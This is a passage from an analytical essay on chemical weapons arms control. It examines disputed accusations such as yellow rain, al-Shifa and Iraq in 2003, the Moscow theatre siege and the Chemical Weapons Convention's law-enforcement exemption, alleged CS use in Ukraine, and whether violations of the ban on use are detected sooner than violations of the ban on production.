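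A raid in November or December would still have been dangerous. The police lacked protective clothing and feared for their officers' lives. Aum had about 20 litres of sarin at the turn of the year, and members facing arrest might have used it. But Aum had destroyed weapons under the threat of a raid in 1990, and did so again in January 1995. Danzig and colleagues conclude that even sporadic police pressure greatly hampered the programme. Kakimi told the Asahi Shimbun that the police could have searched before finishing their investigations and that he felt responsible for "our indecision".

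The threat of a raid had a different effect in March. The condition set out earlier assumes that a leader who refrains from an attack avoids the penalty for it. But the police had let Asahara learn that they were coming while he still had the means to attack. By 18 March he expected them to arrive whether or not he used his remaining sarin, so holding back would have gained him little.

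## Accusations that were wrong or never proved: yellow rain, al-Shifa and Iraq in 2003

For months the Japanese police and press treated Yoshiyuki Kono as the likely culprit in the Matsumoto attack. Governments have made similar mistakes about other states. The United States made three prominent accusations that were wrong or have never been proved, against the Soviet Union and its allies in 1981, a factory in Sudan in 1998, and Iraq in 2003.

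### Yellow rain

In September 1981 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxins to communist forces fighting rebels in Laos and Cambodia. The alleged toxins were trichothecenes, which some moulds produce. Many of the alleged victims were Hmong, a highland people whom the CIA had recruited to fight the communists in Laos before 1975. In *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy*, Tucker (2001) gives the claimed toll by the end of 1981 as at least 6,500 deaths in Laos and 981 in Cambodia.

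Refugees in Thailand described aircraft releasing a yellow liquid that fell like rain, followed by vomiting, bleeding and blisters. They handed over leaves and bark with yellow spots, but no Western observer had seen an attack. A laboratory at the University of Minnesota reported trichothecenes in some of this material and in blood and urine from people who said they had survived attacks.

In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down examined one of the yellow samples under a microscope and found it was mostly pollen. American officials suggested that the Soviets had added the pollen so that the toxin would lodge in people's lungs. But Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, found that the pollen came from plant families common in South-East Asia, and that no two spots had the same mixture, even on a single leaf. A weapons factory would have made something more uniform.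 The grains were also hollow, like pollen that bees have digested.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, went to Thailand with two bee experts in March 1984. They watched wild honeybees, flying almost too high to see, drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more within minutes. Villagers in eastern China had mistaken a similar shower of bee droppings for poison in 1976. Refugees who said they had witnessed chemical attacks also identified bee droppings as the poison when investigators showed them samples.

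This explained the spots but not the toxins. *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) argues that the Minnesota laboratory may have contaminated its samples, because it had worked for years with much larger amounts of the same toxins. The US Army's laboratory tested 251 environmental samples and found no trichothecenes. British, Swedish and French defence laboratories found none either. The American and British laboratories also retested the sample in which the Minnesota laboratory had reported its highest level, 143 parts per million, and could not confirm the result.

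Defenders of the charge replied that the toxins had decayed in storage. Tucker cites a US Navy researcher who found that trichothecenes on plants disappear from a leaf's surface in less than a week. But the Minnesota laboratory had received its strongest sample seven months after the alleged attack. If the toxins decay that fast, it is hard to see how the laboratory found so much. The blood tests have the same problem, because in monkeys a breakdown product of the main toxin was a useful sign of poisoning only for the first six hours, but refugees usually gave blood weeks after the alleged attacks.

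The UN General Assembly voted for an inquiry in December 1980, but Laos and Vietnam refused to admit the experts, who had to rely on refugees. Two years later the experts reported that the allegations had not been proven, but that they could not disregard "circumstantial evidence suggestive of the possible use of some sort of toxic chemical substance".

An American team that worked in Thailand from November 1983 questioned the witnesses again. A man who had said he saw attacks on a village now said he had only heard about them. A resistance leader had lived for eight years on Phu Bia, the mountain where most of the attacks in Laos had supposedly happened, and had never seen one. Earlier interviewers had chosen only refugees who claimed to be eyewitnesses and had asked them leading questions. In November 1985 the team told Washington that the Hmong reports were too incomplete or implausible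 to support conclusions. The government never publicly acknowledged this conclusion. Meselson and Robinson learned of it from declassified telegrams.

*Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?*, published by Katz and Singer in 2007, is the fullest scholarly defence of the charge. They sorted more than 8,500 pages of declassified documents into 12 blocks of evidence, then scored each block for reliability and for how well it supported three explanations: deliberate attacks, natural causes and fabrication. Deliberate attacks scored highest. They concluded that somebody had used lethal chemicals or toxins in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan, but they could not say which substance was used, why, or who supplied it.

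Some of the authors' points are good. Before 1983, more than 60 per cent of refugee reports were consistent with other intelligence, such as known battles and flight paths. Bees could not explain the reports from Afghanistan. But the scores are the authors' judgements, as they admit, and several blocks overlap. The interviews, the data on attacks and the comparison of reports with battles all depend largely on what refugees said, so the method counts much of the same testimony several times. A match with known battles is also weak evidence of gas, since people who flee a battle have been near explosions and smoke whether or not anyone used chemicals.

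Accounts of the blood and urine tests conflict. According to Katz and Singer, 26 of 146 alleged victims tested positive and every control sample was negative. Meselson and Robinson cite an internal military report from 1987 that lists 24 positives among 146 people identified as controls. The figures are so close that one account may have mislabelled the group. If the 146 were controls, the positive results are evidence of false positives or of toxins in ordinary food. The samples have since been destroyed, so nobody can retest them.

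The United States has never withdrawn the charge about South-East Asia, although Robert Gates told the Senate in 1991 that the CIA's allegation about Afghanistan had been false. Many Hmong still reject the bee explanation. The National Security Archive (2022) describes how the poet Mai Der Vang, a daughter of Hmong refugees, worked through thousands of pages of the Archive's records because she felt outsiders had dismissed her people's testimony. The Hmong certainly suffered heavy attacks, and their enemies probably used riot-control agents. The yellow spots were bee droppings, and the case for toxins is very weak. But without access to the villages at the time, no one could rule out every other chemical.

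### Al-Shifa

On 7 August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing 224 people. Thirteen days later American cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan, and killed a guard. American officials said the factory had links to Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda's leader, and made a precursor of the nerve agent VX.

Their only physical evidence was a soil sample that an agent had secretly collected near the factory, in which a laboratory found EMPTA, a precursor of VX. Tucker points out that no other laboratory confirmed the result, nobody took control samples, and nobody verified who had handled the soil. The finding also could not show that the factory had made the EMPTA. Human Rights Watch (1998) added that it showed only that the chemical had been there months before the attack. Yet on the day of the strike an intelligence official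 told reporters "with high confidence" that al-Shifa produced the precursor.

The CIA said EMPTA had no commercial use anywhere. But according to Democracy Now!, an OPCW spokesperson said it had legitimate commercial uses.

The factory's registered owner, Salah Idris, commissioned his own tests. Rouhi (1999), in *Analytical credibility*, reports that European laboratories found neither EMPTA nor its immediate breakdown product in samples from the ruins. The breakdown product should last for years, as the remains of sarin did in the soil at Birjinni. One of the laboratories also added EMPTA to Sudanese soil and recovered less than 2 per cent of it after five days. The CIA's sample had reportedly waited a month for analysis, so the soil was heavily contaminated, something slowed the decay, or the result was wrong.

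Daniel Benjamin, who had worked on counterterrorism at the White House, replied in The New York Review of Books that Idris was suing the United States, and that fire hoses and seasonal rain had washed the site before anyone took the samples. Thomas Tullius, the chemist who presented the results, had never visited the site or published his findings. These are fair reasons not to treat the tests as proof of innocence, but they do not make the original sample stronger evidence.

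Officials had said that al-Shifa belonged to Sudan's Military Industrial Corporation, which made weapons and had received money from bin Laden. According to a declassified American paper posted by the Clinton Library (2026), analysts had inferred the factory's tie to the corporation partly from the soil sample, so the tie could not independently confirm their interpretation of the sample.

The evidence about ownership was also thin. A former money manager for bin Laden said bin Laden had invested in the factory, and another source said he owned it. The US Treasury froze Idris's assets after the strike but released them months later. Officials said defending the freeze in court would have exposed intelligence sources. Idris's $50 million lawsuit over the bombing did not settle the facts either. JURIST's *DC Circuit dismisses suit against US for 1998 executive order* (2009) reports that an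 appeals court upheld the suit's dismissal because the strike was a political question that judges could not review.

Benjamin and his former colleague Steven Simon made the best case for the strike in The New York Review of Books in December 2001. They drew on the testimony of Jamal al-Fadl, a former al-Qaeda member, who said associates had told him the group was helping Sudan make chemical weapons in Khartoum. But he was describing Hilat Koko, a part of the city a few miles from al-Shifa. Benjamin and Simon thought it most plausible that both sites were involved, but they conceded that, given his testimony, the missiles might have hit the wrong one.

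They also acknowledged that cabinet officials had not known that al-Shifa made medicines, although the CIA knew. By one account, the factory supplied more than half of Sudan's pharmaceuticals. Sudan may well have had a chemical weapons programme in the 1990s, but nobody has shown that this factory was part of it.

### Iraq in 2003

In the summer of 1991, while it was deceiving UN inspectors about its chemical weapons, Iraq secretly destroyed some that it had never declared. Later it could offer little proof of what it had destroyed, because no inspector had watched.

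Hans Blix, the head of the UN inspectors, described one of the resulting gaps to the Security Council on 27 January 2003. Iraq had declared using 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, but an Iraqi air force document indicated that it had dropped only 13,000. The missing 6,500 bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of agent. In the accounting equation used earlier for Syria, the uncertain term was L, the amount that Iraq had used, lost or destroyed. Blix called the bombs unaccounted for, which did not mean that they still existed.

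Nine days later the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the Council that Iraq had a stockpile of between 100 and 500 tons of chemical agent, and called this a conservative estimate. He also cited intercepted conversations, satellite photographs and informants, but analysts had interpreted that material believing that the missing weapons were somewhere in Iraq. Records would be missing whether Iraq had hidden the weapons or destroyed them in secret, so the gaps could not show which it had done. Syria's accounts had similar gaps, but its later sarin attacks showed that it still had weapons.

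The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003, and the Iraq Survey Group then searched the country for more than a year, free to go wherever it wanted. According to the Acronym Institute, the group's first head, David Kay, reported in October 2003 that it had found a clandestine network of laboratories but no weapons. In its final report a year later, the group judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. It found no credible sign that Iraq had resumed production since.

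The group did conclude that Saddam Hussein hoped to restart the chemical programme once UN sanctions ended, though it found no formal written plan. He believed chemical weapons had stopped Iranian offensives in the 1980s, and senior officials still regarded Iran as Iraq's main enemy. That gave him a reason not to reveal that he had none left.

The survey group found a small number of old, abandoned chemical munitions in Iraq, and its second head, Charles Duelfer, told the US Senate that he could not rule out a few more, as RFE/RL reported. But in 2014 the New York Times reported that American troops had found roughly 5,000 chemical shells, warheads and bombs between 2004 and 2011. Most had deteriorated, but some still contained mustard agent strong enough to injure the soldiers who handled them. All were made before 1991, so they did not support the claim that Iraq had a current chemical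 weapons programme.

### Why a good test can still mislead

Accusations about hidden programmes are often wrong even when the evidence is fairly accurate, because most suspected sites are innocent. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that 5 per cent of suspected sites are guilty, and that a test catches 80 per cent of the guilty ones but also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the innocent ones. The share of flagged sites that are guilty is

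(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.04 / 0.135

or about 30 per cent. Among 1,000 suspected sites, the test flags 40 of the 50 guilty ones and 95 of the 950 innocent ones. A government that bombed every flagged site would be wrong about 70 per cent of the time.

A second source or an inspection greatly changes the result. The table assumes that the second source is as accurate as the first, and that inspectors who get inside find proof at 95 per cent of guilty sites and wrongly condemn 1 per cent of innocent ones.

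| Evidence against a site | Guilty sites | Innocent sites | Share guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 40 | 95 | about 30% |
| Two independent sources agree | 32 | about 10 | about 77% |
| One test, then an inspection | 38 | about 1 | about 98% |

The second source helps this much only if its errors are independent of the first's. A second laboratory testing the soil from al-Shifa could have caught a mistake in the analysis, but not tampering with the sample in transit. Hundreds of refugees in the same camps who repeat what they heard from one another are not hundreds of independent sources.

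If half of the suspected sites were in violation instead of one in 20, a positive result from the same single test would also be right more often, about 89 per cent of the time. A confirmed sarin attack, as in Syria, can raise the share that much among sites linked to it.

Requiring confirmation lets some guilty sites go undetected. In the example, the first test misses 10 of them and the second source would wrongly clear another eight. An inspection would wrongly clear only two, but it requires the government's consent or the means to overrule it. Laos and Vietnam kept investigators out. Sudan asked the Security Council to have al-Shifa inspected, but according to Human Rights Watch, the Council did not take up the request.

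## The Moscow theatre siege and the law-enforcement exemption

On the evening of 23 October 2002, more than 40 armed Chechen separatists seized the Dubrovka theatre in Moscow, took over 900 people hostage and demanded that Russia withdraw its troops from Chechnya. On the third morning, Russian security forces pumped gas into the auditorium and stormed the building. They freed more than 730 people, but about 125 others died. It was clear who had released the gas, whereas investigators in Syria and Salisbury had to work out who was responsible. The open question was whether Russia's use of the gas had breached the CWC.

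### The gas and the rescue

Much of what outsiders know about the operation comes from the European Court of Human Rights' *Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011), a judgment on complaints by survivors and bereaved relatives. Eighteen suicide bombers sat among the hostages. Experts from the FSB, Russia's security service, later estimated that the attackers' explosives equalled about 76 kilograms of TNT, enough to kill or seriously injure most people in the hall.

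The gas came through the ventilation system between about 5 and 5.30 a.m. on 26 October. Within ten minutes most people were unconscious. Some attackers stayed awake for a while, but none set off a bomb. The security forces killed forty attackers, shooting most of the suicide bombers while they lay unconscious.

Rescue services had spent two days preparing for an explosion. They had brought bulldozers and cranes, and hospitals had called in extra surgeons. No one had told the doctors that the security forces might use gas, so most had to guess the cause from the symptoms. Many recognised opioid poisoning and gave naloxone, which reverses it, but some hospitals and ambulance crews had little or none.

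Mass evacuation began at around 7 a.m., at least an hour and twenty minutes after the gas entered the hall. Rescuers laid many unconscious people on their backs, which left them at risk of choking on their tongues or on vomit. City buses took many of them to hospital. One paramedic rode with 22 victims and no medical equipment in a bus that stopped at every red light. One hospital received 213 survivors within half an hour, while the hospital next to the theatre, which had prepared at least 300 beds, received only 89.

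Medical files give an exact time of death for 60 victims, 49 of whom died at 8 a.m. or later, at least two and a half hours after the gas was released. Those files probably omit victims who died inside the theatre, so the figures overstate how many people doctors could have saved. Even so, many of the dead must have been alive when rescuers carried them out. In 58 cases, the post-mortem reports contained no information about medical treatment.

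Russian investigators attributed the deaths to a combination of stress, thirst, lack of oxygen, long immobility and the gas, and concluded that the gas was only indirectly linked to the deaths. The judges in Strasbourg did not believe this, and called it "unthinkable" that 125 people of different ages and states of health had died almost simultaneously from existing health problems. None of the hostages had died of such problems during the three days of the siege.

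### What was in the gas

An official who spoke to the press soon after the storming did not mention the gas. In November 2003 the FSB told investigators that it had used a mixture based on derivatives of fentanyl, a strong opioid painkiller, but it withheld the formula from them, citing national security.

Chemists at Porton Down identified two ingredients ten years after the siege. In *Analysis of Clothing and Urine from Moscow Theatre Siege Casualties*, Riches, Read and colleagues describe testing clothing from two British survivors and urine from a third survivor. They found carfentanil and remifentanil, both anaesthetics related to fentanyl, on a shirt. The urine contained norcarfentanil, probably formed as the body broke down carfentanil. KSL's *Lethal chemical now used as a drug haunts theater hostages* describes carfentanil as one of the most potent opioids in the world.

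The samples could not show the mixture's proportions or how much of it people had breathed in different parts of the hall. But the result fits both the symptoms and the FSB's description, and there is little reason to doubt it. Identifying the chemicals took a decade, even though the government had never denied carrying out the operation.

### What the Strasbourg judges decided

On 20 December 2011 the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that Russia had not violated the right to life by storming the theatre or by using the gas. But it did find two violations, because the authorities had planned and carried out the rescue badly and had not properly investigated their own conduct. The awards to the 64 applicants totalled about €1.25 million (The Moscow Times, 2011).

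The judges accepted that the hostages were in real danger of mass killing and that the gas made an explosion less likely. They considered the gas dangerous but not indiscriminate, because it left the hostages "a high chance of survival", though that chance depended on the rescue. About one in seven hostages died. That is a high death rate for a weapon that Russia said was meant to put people to sleep, though an explosion could have killed far more.

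Keeping the gas's formula secret helped Russia on one point. The judges said that without the formula they could not establish whether the gas was a "conventional weapon" or identify the rules for its use, so they treated it as an improvised solution to an exceptional crisis. But secrecy counted against Russia when they assessed the investigation, because the team in charge of the operation had destroyed all its working papers and investigators had not questioned the officers who chose the gas and calculated the dose.

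The judges applied the European Convention on Human Rights and did not rule on whether Russia had complied with the CWC. A government that wanted to use a similar gas could cite the judgment in its favour, but the judgment does not show that the CWC allows such use.

### What the CWC lets police use

The CWC defines a toxic chemical as one that can cause "death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm" through its action on life processes. An anaesthetic aerosol meets that definition, so under the general purpose criterion it is lawful only if its purpose, type and quantity are all permitted. Article II lists "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes" among the permitted purposes.

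The treaty separately defines riot control agents, such as the tear gas CS, as chemicals not on any of its schedules which rapidly cause irritation or disabling physical effects that disappear soon after exposure ends. Article I forbids members to use them as a method of warfare, so an army may not fire CS into an enemy trench, although police may use it against rioters.

The treaty does not define law enforcement or state whether the police may use anything stronger than a riot control agent. Those who think they may point to the word "including", which implies that riot control is only one part of law enforcement. Some countries also execute prisoners with lethal drugs, which are not riot control agents, and few people regard that as chemical warfare. On this reading, security forces could use an anaesthetic to end a siege.

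Those who disagree cite the requirement that the type of chemical fit the purpose. The police are supposed to subdue people without killing them, but nobody can control how much of an aerosol each person in a crowded room inhales. A broad exemption would also let a government develop new weapons for its army and call them police equipment.

The word "including" gives good reason to think the exemption covers more than riot control, but the test of types and quantities still applies. The mixture used in Moscow is hard to justify under that test. In 2002, however, the CWC's members had not agreed on what the exemption covered, and none of them appears to have formally accused Russia of a breach.

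Detection was certain and Russia did not deny responsibility. But *a* in the condition set out earlier also includes the chance that other governments accept that the act was a breach, and that chance was close to zero. The ambiguity of the text is probably only part of the reason. Many governments sympathised with Russia over the siege, and some may have wanted to keep the same option for their own police. A clear rule might not have led to a penalty, but it would have made it harder for governments to justify their silence.

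### The 2021 decision

Australia, Switzerland and the United States led the effort to settle the question. They drew on the work of the OPCW's scientific advisers, who had concluded in 2018 that chemicals acting mainly on the central nervous system are not riot control agents. The effects of these chemicals usually go beyond temporary irritation.

The advisers also warned that these chemicals can have a very low safety margin as aerosols. An aerosol spreads unevenly, people react to it differently, and the dose must be large enough to work quickly. All three problems arose in the Moscow operation. Russia told the Strasbourg judges that it had based the dose on an average person's resistance, but some hostages stayed conscious and walked out while others died.

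On 1 December 2021 the CWC's members decided that the aerosolised use of such chemicals "is understood to be inconsistent with law enforcement purposes" (OPCW, *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals*, 2021). They also noted that munitions and devices specifically designed to harm people by releasing these aerosols are chemical weapons. They did not address other permitted purposes, such as medicine, or mention Moscow. They based the decision on the current state of science and asked the advisers to keep the subject under review, so they could reconsider if someone developed a much safer aerosol.

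The vote was 85 to 10, Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents* reports, and 52 states sponsored the text. The draft had only 32 sponsors in March 2021, when Russia circulated a paper about it, *Questions and Answers Regarding the Proposal to Prohibit the Aerosolised Use* (2021).

Russia was the most prominent of the ten opponents. In 2018 it had argued that the convention did not regulate the use of these aerosols for law enforcement. Dando (2020) quotes its later demands that members first clarify the use of riot control agents and define terms such as "law enforcement purposes" and "temporary disabling effect", and then amend the convention, including Article II.

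The request for definitions was reasonable, because the treaty still does not define law enforcement. The demand for an amendment would have given Russia a veto, since an amendment fails if any member votes against it. France voted for the decision and said the CWC was the right framework for the issue (*Statement by the Delegation of the French Republic*, 2021).

The decision's legal force is disputed, because it records how a majority of those voting understand the treaty without changing the text. The Swiss government's *Understanding regarding the aerosolized use of central nervous system-acting chemicals* (2021) describes the practice as now forbidden in national law enforcement. Law in Action's *Treating People Like Roaches* notes that the ten opponents may not feel bound. A treaty interpretation carries most weight when all the parties share it, and fewer than half of the 193 members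 voted for this one. The Swiss description is too confident about Russia. Still, a government that repeated the Moscow operation today could no longer say that other members had left the question open.

### Secret stocks and police equipment

The exemption also makes hidden production harder to challenge, because it gives a laboratory's owner an innocent explanation. Suppose inspectors discovered a government team testing how an opioid aerosol spreads through a building. Before 2021 the government could have replied that it was preparing for the next siege, so it did not have to hide the work completely.

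In the invented figures used earlier, hidden production was worthwhile if its value exceeded about 5 units. If the police explanation lowers the chance that others accept the discovery as a breach from 0.9 to 0.1, the threshold falls to 0.6 units. Better satellites or more inspectors would not help much, because the weak point is how governments interpret the evidence.

The 2021 decision removed the most obvious excuse for offensive work on these aerosols. The US State Department said it showed that countries "cannot hide" such work behind law enforcement. But the decision does not help anyone find a laboratory where the work is being done, and a government can still say that it is developing antidotes or protective equipment. Carfentanil is so potent that the amount in a laboratory may reveal little about the owner's purpose.

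Riot control agents are an even clearer case. Police forces around the world keep CS, and the treaty requires governments to declare the name of each chemical they hold for riot control, but not the quantity. Inspectors who found a warehouse full of ordinary police CS grenades would normally have no breach to report until soldiers used the grenades in battle.

### Riot control agents and chloropicrin in Ukraine

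The war in Ukraine is the current test of that ban. On 1 May 2024 the United States accused Russia of using riot control agents as a method of warfare and of attacking Ukrainian troops with chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War (Shephard Media's *US accuses Russia of using banned chemical weapons in Ukraine*). The Kremlin called the charges baseless. Days later the OPCW said that each side's accusations against the other were "insufficiently substantiated" and that neither had formally asked it to investigate (Kyiv Independent).

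Ukraine then requested technical assistance, which allowed the OPCW to test samples and check how Ukraine had collected them. The resulting reports cover five incidents.

| Incident | What laboratories found | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 20 September 2024, near Illinka | CS in a grenade and in soil from a trench | The OPCW named nobody; Ukraine's own inquiry blames Russian troops |
| 2, 12 and 14 October 2024, near Mariivka and Illinka | CS or related compounds in all the grenades, with traces in soil and vegetation | The OPCW named nobody |
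| 28 February 2025, near Mariivka | CS or related compounds in two grenades, soil and vegetation, and a very low level of CS on a drone | The OPCW named nobody |

The September findings come from the OPCW (2024) and the October findings from the OPCW (2025). The most detailed account, the OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025), concerns the February incident. A Ukrainian border guard said he had intercepted an approaching drone's video feed and recognised power lines across the Dnieper. The head of his post shot at the drone when it was about 30 metres away. It crashed and burned, and the guards found two gas grenades beside it.

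Ukrainian investigators collected the samples the next day without the OPCW team present. The team later interviewed six witnesses, examined messages on their phones and checked the metadata of photographs and videos, and it concluded that the chain of custody was intact. Two laboratories then tested the samples separately. These findings are strong evidence that CS grenades were at the Ukrainian position, and the witnesses' account makes Russian forces the obvious suspects. But the OPCW was not trying to identify who used the grenades, and its report refers only to "opposing troops".

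Russia's mission to the OPCW dismissed the reports as having no real basis, according to TASS. Ukraine held the ground and gathered the evidence, so it could in theory have staged the incidents. But Vladislav Vodolazsky, who commanded a Russian battalion, said in May 2023 that he had dropped chemical grenades on Ukrainian troops, according to the University of Navarra's *The use of Riot Control Agents*.

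On 17 November 2026 the OPCW circulated Ukraine's report on the September 2024 attack. Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026) calls it the first investigation to link the use of CS to the Russian military. Investigators had found a video, on a pro-Russian Telegram channel, of a tear gas grenade falling on Ukrainian troops. *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Russia's envoy replied that the 79-page report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct channel.

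The OPCW confirmed that Ukraine's methods met its technical standards, but this did not amount to endorsing the accusation against Russia. The video alone would be weak evidence, but together with the grenade from the trench, the laboratory results and Vodolazsky's claim, it makes a convincing case that Russian troops have used CS in battle.

It is harder to judge how often Russia has used riot control agents or other toxic chemicals in the war. Ukraine counts about 14,000 cases since 2022 and says 3,000 of them left soldiers needing medical attention. That total may be roughly right, but it comes from one side in the war, and the OPCW's laboratories have tested samples from five incidents, or about one in 2,800.

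The evidence for chloropicrin is weaker still, because the OPCW's laboratories identified CS. The Moscow Times (2025) reports that Britain has made the same accusation as the United States, and both may have intelligence they have not published. Russia has accused Ukraine of chloropicrin attacks on 6 January and 17 April 2026, according to the Russian outlet Vesti. Neither side's allegation has public laboratory evidence like that for CS.

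Police consider CS mild and it rarely kills anyone directly, but it can help troops kill people with ordinary weapons. Ukraine (2026) told the OPCW in March that Russian forces use it to drive soldiers out of their shelters. Reuters, in Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026), cites Western intelligence findings that Russian troops then fire on the soldiers in the open.

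Unlike the operation in Moscow, this would clearly be a breach if the accusations are true, which has made it easier for other governments to object. The United States imposed sanctions on Russian government bodies and companies, and on 25 November 2026 officials from 34 countries and the European Union demanded an end to the practice (Fenbert, 2026, *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents as weapons*). Two years after laboratories first confirmed CS at the front, those governments were still asking for the OPCW's mechanisms to be used to identify the perpetrators.

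## Whether the ban on use has held better than the ban on production

The cases from Iraq to Ukraine allow a direct comparison of the two bans. Times in the table run from the attack or, for a hidden programme, from the start of production or concealment. An attribution counts as accepted once an international body, a court or a group of governments has named the culprit, even if the culprit denies it.

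| Act | Stage | Time to detection | Time to accepted attribution | Source of the decisive evidence | Did it stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's gas attacks on Iran, from 1983 | Use | Months | About 2½ years | UN specialists and Iraqi prisoners | Not before the ceasefire |
| Iraq's sarin attacks on Shia rebels, 1991 | Use | 13 years | 13 years | Former Iraqi officials | No known repeat |
| Matsumoto, 1994 | Use | 6 days | About a year | Japanese police | No, the Tokyo attack followed |
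| Moscow theatre, 2002 | Use | Same day | Same day, but not as a breach | Survivors and doctors | No known repeat |
| Ghouta, 2013 | Use | Same day | No UN or OPCW finding | UN inspectors | No, chlorine attacks followed |
| Seven Syrian chlorine attacks, 2014–2018 | Use | Within days | 1½ to more than 9 years | UN and OPCW investigators | Not for four years |
| Khan Shaykhun, 2017 | Use | Same day | Under 7 months | UN and OPCW investigators | No, chlorine attacks continued |
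| Salisbury, 2018 | Use | Within 9 days | Weeks | British and OPCW laboratories | Probably not |
| Navalny, 2020 | Use | Weeks | Within about a year | German and OPCW laboratories | Probably not |
| Navalny, 2024 | Use | 2 years | 2 years | Smuggled samples | Unknown |
| Chlorine in Sudan, 2024 (alleged) | Use | Months | Not settled | Witnesses and journalists | Unknown |
| CS near Illinka, Ukraine, 2024 | Use | Months | Not settled | OPCW laboratories and Ukrainian investigators | No |
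| Soviet Novichok programme, from 1971 | Production | 20 years | 23 years, in private talks | A Soviet chemist | Apparently not |
| Iraq's VX, concealed from 1991 | Production | About 4 years | About 4 years | UN inspectors and a defector | Yes, before exposure |
| Aum's sarin, from 1993 | Production | 16 months | 20 months | Japanese police | Yes, after a raid |
| Syria's undeclared stock, from 2013 | Stockpiling | About 4 years, by inference | About 7 years | Samples from attacks | Only after Assad fell |
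| Sudan's alleged stockpile | Stockpiling | At least 2 years | Not settled | Leaked documents | Unknown |

Yellow rain, al-Shifa and the supposed Iraqi stockpile of 2003 are left out because nobody has proved a breach, so there is no date to count from. Iraq's wartime factory is also left out, since it is unclear when other governments first learned of it.

In seven of the 12 entries for use, outsiders knew of the attack within about a month. All five hidden programmes took at least 16 months to come to light. The difference is much smaller for identifying who was responsible, because it is usually obvious who owns a secret plant but often unclear who carried out an attack.

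Hardly any violators stopped because they were found out. Iraq's chemical attacks on Iran ended with the war, and Syria's concealment ended with a change of government. Aum is the main exception, because the police could raid it once they discovered what it was doing.

### Evidence for and against

An attack comes to light sooner than secret production, and laboratories in several countries can test the same blood or soil for evidence of it. The evidence for secret production is often intelligence that a government will not publish, or a single sample that nobody can retest, as at al-Shifa.

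Chemical attacks by states are also rare. Eight states have declared stockpiles under the CWC, and the table lists only three of them (Iraq, Syria and Russia) as users. According to The Trench's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015), the share of independent states with an offensive chemical weapons programme was at its highest on the eve of the Second World War. Yet Germany and its main European enemies fought for nearly six years without using gas against each other on the battlefield.

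However, Iraq and Syria, the worst violators, kept using gas after UN inspectors had confirmed it. Governments have also let inspectors watch them destroy their declared weapons, so production and storage are not always hidden. But a government that declares its arsenal has usually already decided to give it up, so its compliance is weak evidence about governments that have not decided to disarm.

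Counting violators cannot settle whether the ban on use has held better than the ban on production. A CWC member that attacks with sarin must already have broken the ban on possessing it, so the ban on using sarin can never have more violators than the ban on having it, whatever the evidence. Tear gas is an exception because police may lawfully hold it. It would be more informative to know how many governments with secret weapons refrain from using them.

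### Programmes that never enter the record

Nobody knows how many secret production programmes there have been. SIPRI could list every actual or alleged use of chemical or biological weapons in war that it knew of between 1914 and 1970, but a similar list of secret programmes would include only those that had been discovered. CSIS's *Rigid Structures, Evolving Threat* describes the elimination of "most known" chemical weapons programmes by 2010, but nobody can calculate what share of the unknown ones had been eliminated.

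Counting only known violators could greatly overstate compliance. In the cases above, two of the CWC's 193 members, Syria and Russia, were found to have kept back weapons or programmes. If outsiders discover every such breach, about 99 per cent of members comply. If they discover one in five, there are likely ten violators and compliance is about 95 per cent. If they discover one in 20, there are about 40 violators and compliance falls to 79 per cent. The record is compatible with all of these figures, so none is an estimate of actual compliance. Recent programmes have also had less time to come to light.

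The exposed programmes are also an unusual group. Investigators learned of them through a defector, a lost war, a fallen government or a poisoned victim. A programme can remain secret indefinitely if its owner stays in power, keeps the scientists loyal and never uses the weapons. Secret programmes therefore look more likely to lead to attacks than they are. Suppose that three of ten secret programmes lead to an attack, and that outsiders have a 90 per cent chance of discovering each of those three but only a 20 per cent chance of discovering each of the other seven. On average, they will find 2.7 programmes that led to an attack and 1.4 that did not. About two-thirds of the known programmes will have led to an attack, compared with 30 per cent of all programmes.

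The record of use also has gaps, as Iraq's attacks on Shia rebels show, but the count of large attacks is probably far more complete than the record of production.

### Other reasons for not using gas

If governments break the ban on use less often than the ban on production, the reason may not be that use is easier to see. They may think gas has little military value, fear retaliation, have officers who dislike it, or consider it immoral.

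The political scientist Jeffrey Legro compared such explanations in *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), a study of Britain and Germany in the Second World War. Before the war, governments had tried to restrict submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilians, and the use of gas. Once the war began, only the restraint on gas held. Legro attributed the difference to military culture, meaning each service's settled beliefs about how to fight. The German submarine service had prepared to attack trade and the Royal Air Force to bomb the enemy's homeland, while neither country's army had made gas central to its plans.

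Legro's comparison is also a good test of whether visibility is enough to produce restraint, though that was not its purpose. Everyone could see a burning city, and a government soon noticed when its merchant ships failed to arrive. If visibility were enough, the other two limits, on bombing cities and attacking merchant ships, should have held as well.

The effect of military culture is hard to separate from other explanations for why armies did not use gas. An army that wants to advance quickly has a practical reason to avoid contaminating the ground ahead of it. Officers may also have neglected gas because the public had condemned it, in which case the moral rule influenced them through military culture. The culture was also not strong enough to rule gas out altogether, since Britain prepared to use it against a German landing in 1940.

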